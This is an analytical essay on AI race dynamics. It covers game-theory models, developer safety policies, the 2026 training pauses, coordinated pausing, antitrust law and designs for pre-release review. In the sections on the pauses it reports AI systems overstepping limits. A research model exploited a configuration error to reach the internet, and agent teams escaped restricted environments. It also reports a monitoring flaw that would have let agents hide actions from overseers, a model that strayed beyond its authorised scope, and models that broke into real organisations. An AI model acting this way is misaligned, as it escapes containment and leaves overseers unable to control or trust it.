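Information looks much more useful once developers can respond to it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two developers who each advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. A developer's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, while the risk of a disaster that ends both developers' profits depends on the more advanced technology. A developer gains from further work that raises its profits by 5 percent and carries a 3 percent risk of disaster, and it loses if the two figures are reversed. The paper shows that if each developer immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk would overtake the gain if its rival stood still. Each knows that the other will see it stop and then want to stop too.

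If news that one developer has stopped reaches its rival too slowly, the first cannot count on the second to follow in time, and it is possible that neither ever stops. Both also race until disaster strikes when one thinks it fairly likely that the other will never stop, whatever happens. Faster detection does not always help, though, because it can tempt each developer to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

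*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models AI developers who can pause and restart development. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading AI model gets ahead of it. Developers race if the danger is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. At levels in between, either outcome can sustain itself. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely but does not rule out a race.

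This model also covers internal use. Restraint is harder to maintain when developers can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a developer that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. A duty to report internal models could therefore inform officials and also reassure competitors, but it would reassure competitors only if they learned something from the reports or trusted the authority to act on them. According to Fudenberg and Koh's survey of earlier work, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) also studied how ignorance of rivals' uneven capabilities affects spending on safety.

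### One developer's restraint against a rule for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the value of a rule that binds every developer. In its model, three developers each choose what share of their computing to devote to making AI more capable. The period modeled begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. Reaching that endpoint earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. But faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any developer destroys all three.

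A developer will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The reduction a racing developer demands is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. With three developers, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent. A common rule slows everyone together, so nobody's odds change, and the industry takes account of the whole hazard instead of a third of it. It then accepts a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

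| Who slows down | Computing spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% each | 75% |
| One developer | 0.06% for that one, 35% for each rival | 57% |
| All three, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% each | 47% |
| All three, with no limit on delay | 0.06% each | 6% |

Achieving the lowest risk requires something close to a moratorium, with the period lasting 69 months instead of 18. The 12-month case is closer to what a legislature might pass, and it still results in less risk than a near-total stop by one developer.

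Gan calls the inputs illustrative, so these percentages are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the danger at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a benefit of 21 percentage points rather than 69. The comparison between one developer and all of them is more reliable than the size of either effect.

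In the same model, compulsory safety work can lead developers to race harder, which offsets part of its benefit. If all three developers raise the share of their computing devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent but remain free to choose their speed, the risk falls only to about 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common limit on speed, it would fall to 4 percent. Gan concludes that Trump's accord with the six companies will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

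In the two-developer game, a developer rushes no matter what its rival does. In Gan's model, developers slow down somewhat when one of them stops, but if the prize is smaller, they can respond to modest restraint by speeding up. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models developers that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In that model, a credible promise to be careful leads rivals to slow down. Such a promise is hard to make credible without someone to enforce it.

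In both models, as Armstrong and his co-authors also found, races with more developers tend to be more dangerous. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that when there are few developers, limiting their resources can backfire, because a developer with more resources may spend some of the extra on safety. A cap on computing may therefore work quite differently from a rule on release, even if both slow developers down.

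### A dilemma or a question of trust

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the idea that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma at all. In an ordinary arms race, the winner gains at the loser's expense. If AI might destroy everyone, however, the winner may lose too. The argument in Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, runs roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: A developer that builds dangerous AI may be among the victims of the disaster.
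- Premise 2: If that is likely enough, building is a bad bet for a developer whose rivals are holding back.
- Premise 3: A developer that would rather hold back when its rivals do needs only assurance that they will.
- Conclusion: If the danger is great enough, developers can stop without anyone forcing them to.

Her example has two players. Building costs one unit, and a player that builds alone takes ten from the other. But if anybody builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both lose ten in a disaster. The average results for one player are:

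| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player now wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Mutual restraint is stable because neither player gains by breaking it. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent and a stag hunt between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, no sensible player would build even if the other did.

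*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post, gives a more general threshold. If winning has value W and disaster does harm D, trust is enough to sustain restraint once the chance of disaster exceeds W / (W + D). The threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. On this view, people who think the chance of disaster is modest but the harm would be enormous should also expect restraint to be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) and Katzke and Futerman (2024) make related arguments about competition between countries.

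A developer still needs strong assurance that its rival will hold back. In Grace's example, if the developer puts the probability of that at q, holding back is worth −10 × (1 − q) on average and building is worth −q − 6 × (1 − q), so holding back is better only if q is above 80 percent. With four rivals that decide independently, any one of which could spoil the restraint, each would have to be about 95 percent likely to hold back. Once both players are racing, neither gains by stopping alone, because its payoff would fall from −6 to −10. Wioletta Dziuda, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, similarly told UChicago News that developers race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

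Much of the disagreement arises because people have different disasters in mind. The bills in Congress typically define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A disaster of that size might ruin one developer and send its customers to its rivals. Grace's first premise is much weaker for such a disaster, and it may fail for a developer large enough to survive the lawsuits. The premise obviously holds for human extinction. A legislature that worries about both kinds of disaster cannot rely on assurance alone. An adequate penalty on every developer works in a prisoner's dilemma, and in a stag hunt it also gives each developer a reason to expect the others to show restraint.

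Developers may also disagree about how likely a disaster is. One that puts the chance at 30 percent may be willing to stop if others do, while a rival that puts it at 1 percent sees an ordinary race. The cautious developer then has good reason not to trust its rival to stop, even if the 30 percent estimate is correct.

The fact that developers are moving fast does not prove that racing is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race when it is not in their interest, like cities competing to drag in wooden horses that may contain either treasure or enemy soldiers. But developers that have misjudged their interests are still racing, and assurances from rivals will not make them stop.

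### What a lead is worth

All these results depend heavily on how much a developer gains by being ahead. In Gan's main example, three developers that arrive together each have a 33 percent chance of the prize. Under the same formula, a developer that arrives a month after the other two has about a 32 percent chance, and one that arrives a year late has about a 17 percent chance. On these figures, a 30-day review that applied to only one developer would hardly affect its chances, while a year's wait for a licence would halve them. But Gan did not measure the value of a lead in a market; he chose it so that racing developers would spend half their computing on capability. If the first to arrive takes everything, a delay of a day could be decisive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries, also lets the winner's advantage range from nothing to everything.

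Developers race less when a lead is worth less. In Gan's model, halving the importance of a lead reduces the share of computing used for capability from 50 to about 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. A lead is worth less when customers can easily switch to a later and better model, or when competitors catch up within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan say open-weight developers do. But a developer that leads for only a few months may feel it has to hurry its next release too.

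Customers can also reward safety. A bank or hospital may pay more for a model that does not leak its records, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that developers may have some profit motive for safety, while warning that competition can distort it. In the two-developer game, if a developer known for its caution earns an extra 1.5 for staying careful when its rival rushes, it earns 3.5 in total, compared with 3 for rushing, so it no longer has to rush too. But the rival still earns more by rushing than by being careful, because a reputation for safety is worth most to a company whose competitors lack one. Customer demand may therefore leave one developer careful and the other rushing, the same result as a penalty that is slightly too small. Customers also pay for their own safety, and have little reason to pay extra for a lower risk that the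 model will help somebody attack a stranger.

### Players and companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a simplified race in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which ran the same game with language models as the players, gives the rules. A safe choice advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it took nine rounds on average. Unsafe choices brought higher immediate payoffs but added to the risk that the player would lose everything at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

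The experimenters found that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, which appetite for risk alone did not explain. This supports the claim that people take risks because of what a competitor does. But an unsafe player in the experiment risked only their own winnings, whereas a catastrophe at one developer could hurt its rivals and the public. The participants also had no boards, investors or regulators to answer to.

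The formal models have similar gaps. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players and a fixed rate of learning about safety, and lists both as limitations. In Gan's model, developers keep the same research share for the whole period and earn nothing from customers during it. Most of these models assume that caution slows developers down, although some safety work, such as making an AI system follow instructions reliably, also improves the product. Nobody has measured the payoffs for real companies, so a legislature cannot use the models to work out how large a penalty would have to be.

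Most of them also assume that a developer knows how much risk it is taking. OpenAI's staff misjudged the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. A rule that removed every competitive reason to hurry would not have corrected that mistake, though OpenAI might have had less to lose by stopping the test.

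## What developers do when they pause alone or together

Mathematical models cannot establish how real companies behave, but events in 2026 provided some evidence. OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models, and Anthropic delayed training its next one, so competition does not always prevent a single developer from holding back. However, both companies had already stated in writing how far they could relax their own precautions if a rival was careless.

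### Exits in the written policies

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. The original policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

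Anthropic's pledge always included an exception, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one stops while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. In Gan's model, by contrast, even one developer that nearly stops makes a catastrophe less likely. Nobody has tested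 either claim on real companies.

The new policy still obliges Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research itself, in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but the duty lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
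- **Its competitors are safe.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither covers a close race in which one rival is careless, or in which outsiders cannot tell whether any rival is. The policy requires no delay in such a race, even though the pressure to cut corners is greatest there. Anthropic has in effect promised to behave like a player in Grace's stag hunt, who holds back only when confident that everyone else will.

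The gap now matters in practice. In the weeks before 30 November, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable". But Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a lead.

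Later versions soften this a little. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. The July text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the two conditions do not cover. If the risk from other companies' models is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve. These are real checks, but the company's own institutions carry them out.

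Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came round to it. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they accept its point that the old policy discouraged candour, because a company that admitted its model had crossed a threshold might have had to stop. On balance they prefer honesty about the limits to a promise that nobody will keep, although they worry that other developers will copy the weaker pledge without the new reporting duties. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily get the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

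OpenAI's exit dates from April 2025. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
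- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The test of overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous model is on sale, a second like it may add little to the danger and a third even less. Each developer could therefore pass the test in turn while safeguards declined across the industry. The promise to keep safeguards above the rival's level sets a minimum, but a low one if the rival has almost none. OpenAI also doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree. Its leadership decides and a board committee oversees the decisions, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

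### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August 2026, less than three weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities. It paused some of the work on the model, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). On 18 August it announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises on tasks and software rewards good results.

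OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold but continued smaller runs and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet, then let individual projects restart after checking them. Work on customer products and other research continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

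OpenAI used the time to better isolate its test environments and extend its monitoring. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule might have made a difference on 27 June, when a test continued after an alert. The monitoring raises computing costs by about 20 percent for the work it covers. On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers, AFP reported.

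The September pause was broader and shorter. A research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

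No outsider had confirmed that the repairs worked. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

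OpenAI has held back one model for longer. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited the model as an example of the company's willingness to wait. OpenAI's models now need one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before reaching customers. The company's own advisory group and board committee may examine the results.

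### Anthropic's delay

In August Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had recently disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during evaluations. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei wrote that no security incident had caused the delay, and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied by January.

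Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improves. It moved more than 100 staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models, though it may use the model for safety work.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and METR's latest findings give this some support. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025. On Gan's illustrative figures, however, a developer that arrives six weeks after two equal rivals has a 31 percent chance of the prize instead of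 33. Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public on 19 November, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can have many causes, but the rise gives no sign that investors penalize a delay of this length.

### What the pauses say about the race

OpenAI's pause did not stop its rivals from releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, while OpenAI's training was at a standstill. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes commentary. The pause may still have slowed rivals slightly, as it would in Gan's model, but these releases are not evidence either way, because work on the models began long before the pause.

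After Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that their own pause had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, which they had accepted without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. OpenAI did not quantify the disadvantage, but the complaint fits the theory, in which a careful developer loses because it cannot see what its rivals do.

Two leading developers stopped, and both were still in business and close to the lead afterwards. That makes it hard to maintain the strong form of the race objection, that no developer can stop alone and stay competitive. OpenAI paused once for two weeks and once for 11 days, so a 30-day hold on one model is not far beyond what a leading company has already been through.

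But each developer chose when to pause, what to exempt and when it was safe to resume. Pausing after a break-in is also partly self-interested, because another incident could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint for its own sake, but it is only one delay. None of this suggests that a company would pause for a year while competitors overtook it, and Anthropic says fairly openly in its policy that it might not.

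The waiting period shows most clearly how long a developer will pause alone and how long it would pause if all developers had to. Anthropic imposes 14 days on itself. Amodei wants Congress to impose 60 to 90 days on all developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

### Agreeing on a slower pace

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between industry and governments, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what others did. The Indian news agency ANI reported at the time that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match this commitment.

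An embedded evaluator has access like an employee's and can see internal models, test results and alerts as they appear. This could help with the problem Altman and Brockman described, since a developer would have more reason to believe a rival's claim to be careful if someone independent had checked it. But this works only if the evaluator is allowed to report problems, and OpenAI kept a right to redact METR's findings on the July attack. An evaluator cannot order a halt, so the pledge makes a broken promise easier to detect but does not prevent one.

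Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). His example shows that a developer can delay a product without any agreement. But Meta alone decided when the model was ready, so its delay is weak evidence that other developers will do the same.

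Meta did sign the White House accord of 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not ask for a general slowdown, so an opponent of one could easily sign it. The auditors may eventually produce reliable information about each company's precautions, and any later agreement on the pace of development would need that information.

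In his second essay, Amodei argued that voluntary action by individual companies was not enough and that the requirements must become mandatory. Williams and Freund had said in the spring that Anthropic's own reasoning implied this. Amodei still rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He set out five principles for a federal law and said he would prioritize arguing for one, Asianet Newsable reported.

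Altman and Brockman replied with a proposal for common standards. Each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The levels would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published values. If each company measured perplexity in its own way, companies could easily dispute who had passed a limit. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

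### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for a joint pause is older than any of these events. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that dangerous test results should trigger a pause at several developers at once. The scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
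3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Developers study the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose a test shows that developer A's new model can take control of a power grid's computers. A stops training and releasing such models and alerts developers B and C, which stop work on comparable models. All three then improve their security and their safeguards against misuse, and resume when they pass the agreed tests. Their competitive positions change little, which removes A's main reason to hide the result.

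The hard part is deciding what counts as related work. Suppose A's model fails the tests and B has a weaker model that would pass them. If B may keep improving its model, it can catch up while A waits, but making B stop would halt work on a product that nobody has found to be dangerous. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in what makes a developer comply.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Where it could fail |
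|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | A developer can ignore the pressure or test too gently |
| Collective agreement | It has agreed with other developers to do so | Members may cheat, and others may never join |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests everyone's models, and all have agreed to stop if any fails | Developers can leave or withhold access |
| Legal requirement | The law requires tests and a pause | Legislators may choose poor tests or set them too late |

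The pauses of 2026 come closest to the voluntary version, but without its third step. Under the scheme, a failure at OpenAI would have been enough for Anthropic to pause. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training in August, after OpenAI's disclosure, but its own models had also caused incidents, so there is no sign that it was following OpenAI's lead.

A shared auditor is a considerable improvement on a simple agreement between developers. Developers that test their own models have a strong reason not to find problems, because a failure stops their work and annoys the other developers. An auditor that serves all of them has less to lose by reporting a failure, provided they cannot easily fire it. It can also tell one developer that another's model has failed without revealing how that model was built.

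### When a joint pause breaks antitrust law

Competitors that agree to stop releasing products would normally expect antitrust authorities to investigate. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Serious violations are crimes, and private parties can recover three times their losses.

The law requires an agreement, so a developer that pauses on its own does not break this section, even if it hopes others will follow. Several developers may also pause at the same time for independent reasons. But courts can infer an agreement from circumstances, for instance if executives meet and each company then does something that makes business sense only if the others do it too. Pausing in a close race is a fairly good example of such an action.

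The restraint must also be unreasonable. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those that fix prices or simply limit output. They judge others by the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. A promise by the leading developers to release nothing new for six months looks much like a limit on output. Courts would be far more likely to allow an agreement to use the same safety test if each company remained free to decide what to do about the result.

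Developers would reply that the pause protects the public. The Supreme Court heard a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left that question to Congress. Developers who justified a joint pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making almost the same argument.

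Competition authorities have particular reason to distrust agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. An AI pause differs from these agreements because it would hold back the dangerous product rather than a safeguard. But an agreement on common AI safeguards could have the same effect as the carmakers' agreements if it stopped any developer from offering better ones.

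Of the four versions of coordinated pausing, the collective agreement carries the most antitrust risk. The shared auditor carries a similar risk because developers have still agreed to stop when a competitor fails a test, though independent tests and fair procedures would help their case. Voluntary pausing is safe if each developer decides independently. A legal requirement is the safest, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. American antitrust law also generally permits them to lobby for that law together.

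In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that approval by officials without authority from Congress gave oil companies no antitrust immunity. By the same reasoning, a White House accord alone could not protect developers that later agreed to pause together.

The Justice Department can issue a business review letter telling companies whether it intends to challenge a plan, but private parties and state attorneys general can still sue. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, if the US attorney general finds that no less anticompetitive agreement would do. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. It is uncertain whether Section 708 could cover an agreement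 to produce less.

Congress could remove the doubt with an antitrust exemption written for AI. Established developers could use it to protect themselves by declaring a pause whenever a smaller competitor was about to overtake them, or by discussing prices while they discussed safety. Congress could guard against this by limiting the exemption to pauses that follow a failed independent test, setting an end date, barring talk of prices and product plans, and letting an official end the pause early. Developers that sell in Europe would still have to comply with European competition law.

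## Review and approval before release

A law that puts every developer's models through the same review avoids the antitrust problem. Its effectiveness depends mostly on who makes the final decision and what happens if officials run out of time.

### Four designs compared

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the only one of the four designs in force. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic espionage and code-breaking agency, determine which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to let the government examine these models early.

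The same day, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, objected that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make NSA review compulsory. The government technology news service MeriTalk reports that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

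In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a compulsory testing programme at the Energy Department in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

The fourth design is a full approval rule. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, discusses licences for releasing frontier models, and possibly for developing them. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) works out a scheme in which the largest projects need permission before training and again before release.

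| | Order 14409 | American AI Security Act | S. 2938 | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| What officials receive | Access to the model | The model and details of its training, safety tests and release plans | On request, the code, training data, weights and design details | Whatever evidence the authority requires |
| What they look for | Hacking ability | Hacking ability and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Weapons potential, deception, self-copying and automated AI research, among others | Whatever dangers the law names |
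| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer, generally after carrying out the NSA's recommendations | The developer, once it has taken part | The authority |
| If time runs out | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | The bill sets no time limit | The model stays blocked |

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and its staff start using it a week later. The developer plans to give a few security companies access on 1 May and everyone else on 1 June.

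The developer can ask whether the order covers its model, but it cannot tell from published rules because the NSA's test is classified. If the developer volunteers, officials get the model up to 30 days before those security companies do, so as early as about 1 April. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer would have to submit the model by 2 April to be sure of a public release on 1 June, because the NSA has 30 days to review it and can extend the review once by another 30. S. 2938 sets no submission date, but it defines deployment as giving anyone access "outside the custody of the developer", so the developer would have to be taking part by 1 May, when the security companies get the model.

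Officials also need access to the model they are testing. A tester who can only send it questions sees only its answers, while one who holds the weights (the trained parameters) can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, which shows what a thief could do with it. But each extra copy of the weights could itself be stolen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract malicious actors. The order requires protections for confidentiality and against insiders. S. 2938 lets officials demand far more but has no comparable clause.

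If the testers find that the model can take over a hospital's network without human help, under the order they can tell the developer, which may fix the problem or not. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could recommend that the model refuse such requests and that only vetted customers get its hacking tools, and the developer would generally have to comply before release. If nobody knew how to carry out a recommendation, the model could not be released, at least until the deadline. Checking whether a fix had worked would also use up some of the 60 days.

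S. 2938 would require a formal report on a model's risks but would not set a standard the model must meet to be released. A developer that had cooperated fully could release the model the day after a report found serious risks, while one that refused to cooperate could not release it and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill is mainly a way to gather evidence for a later decision. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

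Other proposals in Congress come closer to requiring approval before release. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill from December 2024 that has since lapsed, would have set up a safety review office and banned the deployment of risky models, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring.

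The administration has kept the order's framework secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews finish on time or whether developers act on the findings. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still unpublished in September.

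A developer that volunteers for government review accepts a delay that its rival can avoid by declining. The review may add little delay if the government tests the model while the developer is still running its own tests. It adds more if officials ask for changes, which is also when the review matters most.

### When officials run out of time

A deadline protects developers from an official who never decides, but a government that misses it loses its chance to review. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, identifies this problem in a proposal for compulsory testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It points out that the review would bind developers only as far as the centre had the capacity to carry it out.

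American drug law once had a similar default. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly judging its application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress changed the default, requiring companies to wait for FDA approval.

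The American AI Security Act gives the NSA a single extension, so a reviewer in Kelsey's position would have to finish within 60 days unless the Commerce Department's rules allowed the NSA to restart the review period when a submission was incomplete. Without such a rule, a developer could gain by answering questions slowly. Pausing the review period while the developer owes the government an answer would remove that incentive.

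Queues would make the deadline harder to meet. Suppose one team needs a month for each review, so it can complete 12 a year, and models arrive at random times. The average wait before a review begins is

wait in months = u / (2 × (1 − u))

where u is the share of the team's time that reviews take up. With six models a year, u is one half and the wait is half a month. With ten models it is two and a half months, and with 11 it is five and a half. At ten models a year, the average wait alone is longer than the American AI Security Act's 60 days, so many models would reach the deadline before anyone had examined them. Under an approval rule those models would stay blocked. The same shortage of staff would turn one law into hardly any review and the other into something close to a moratorium.

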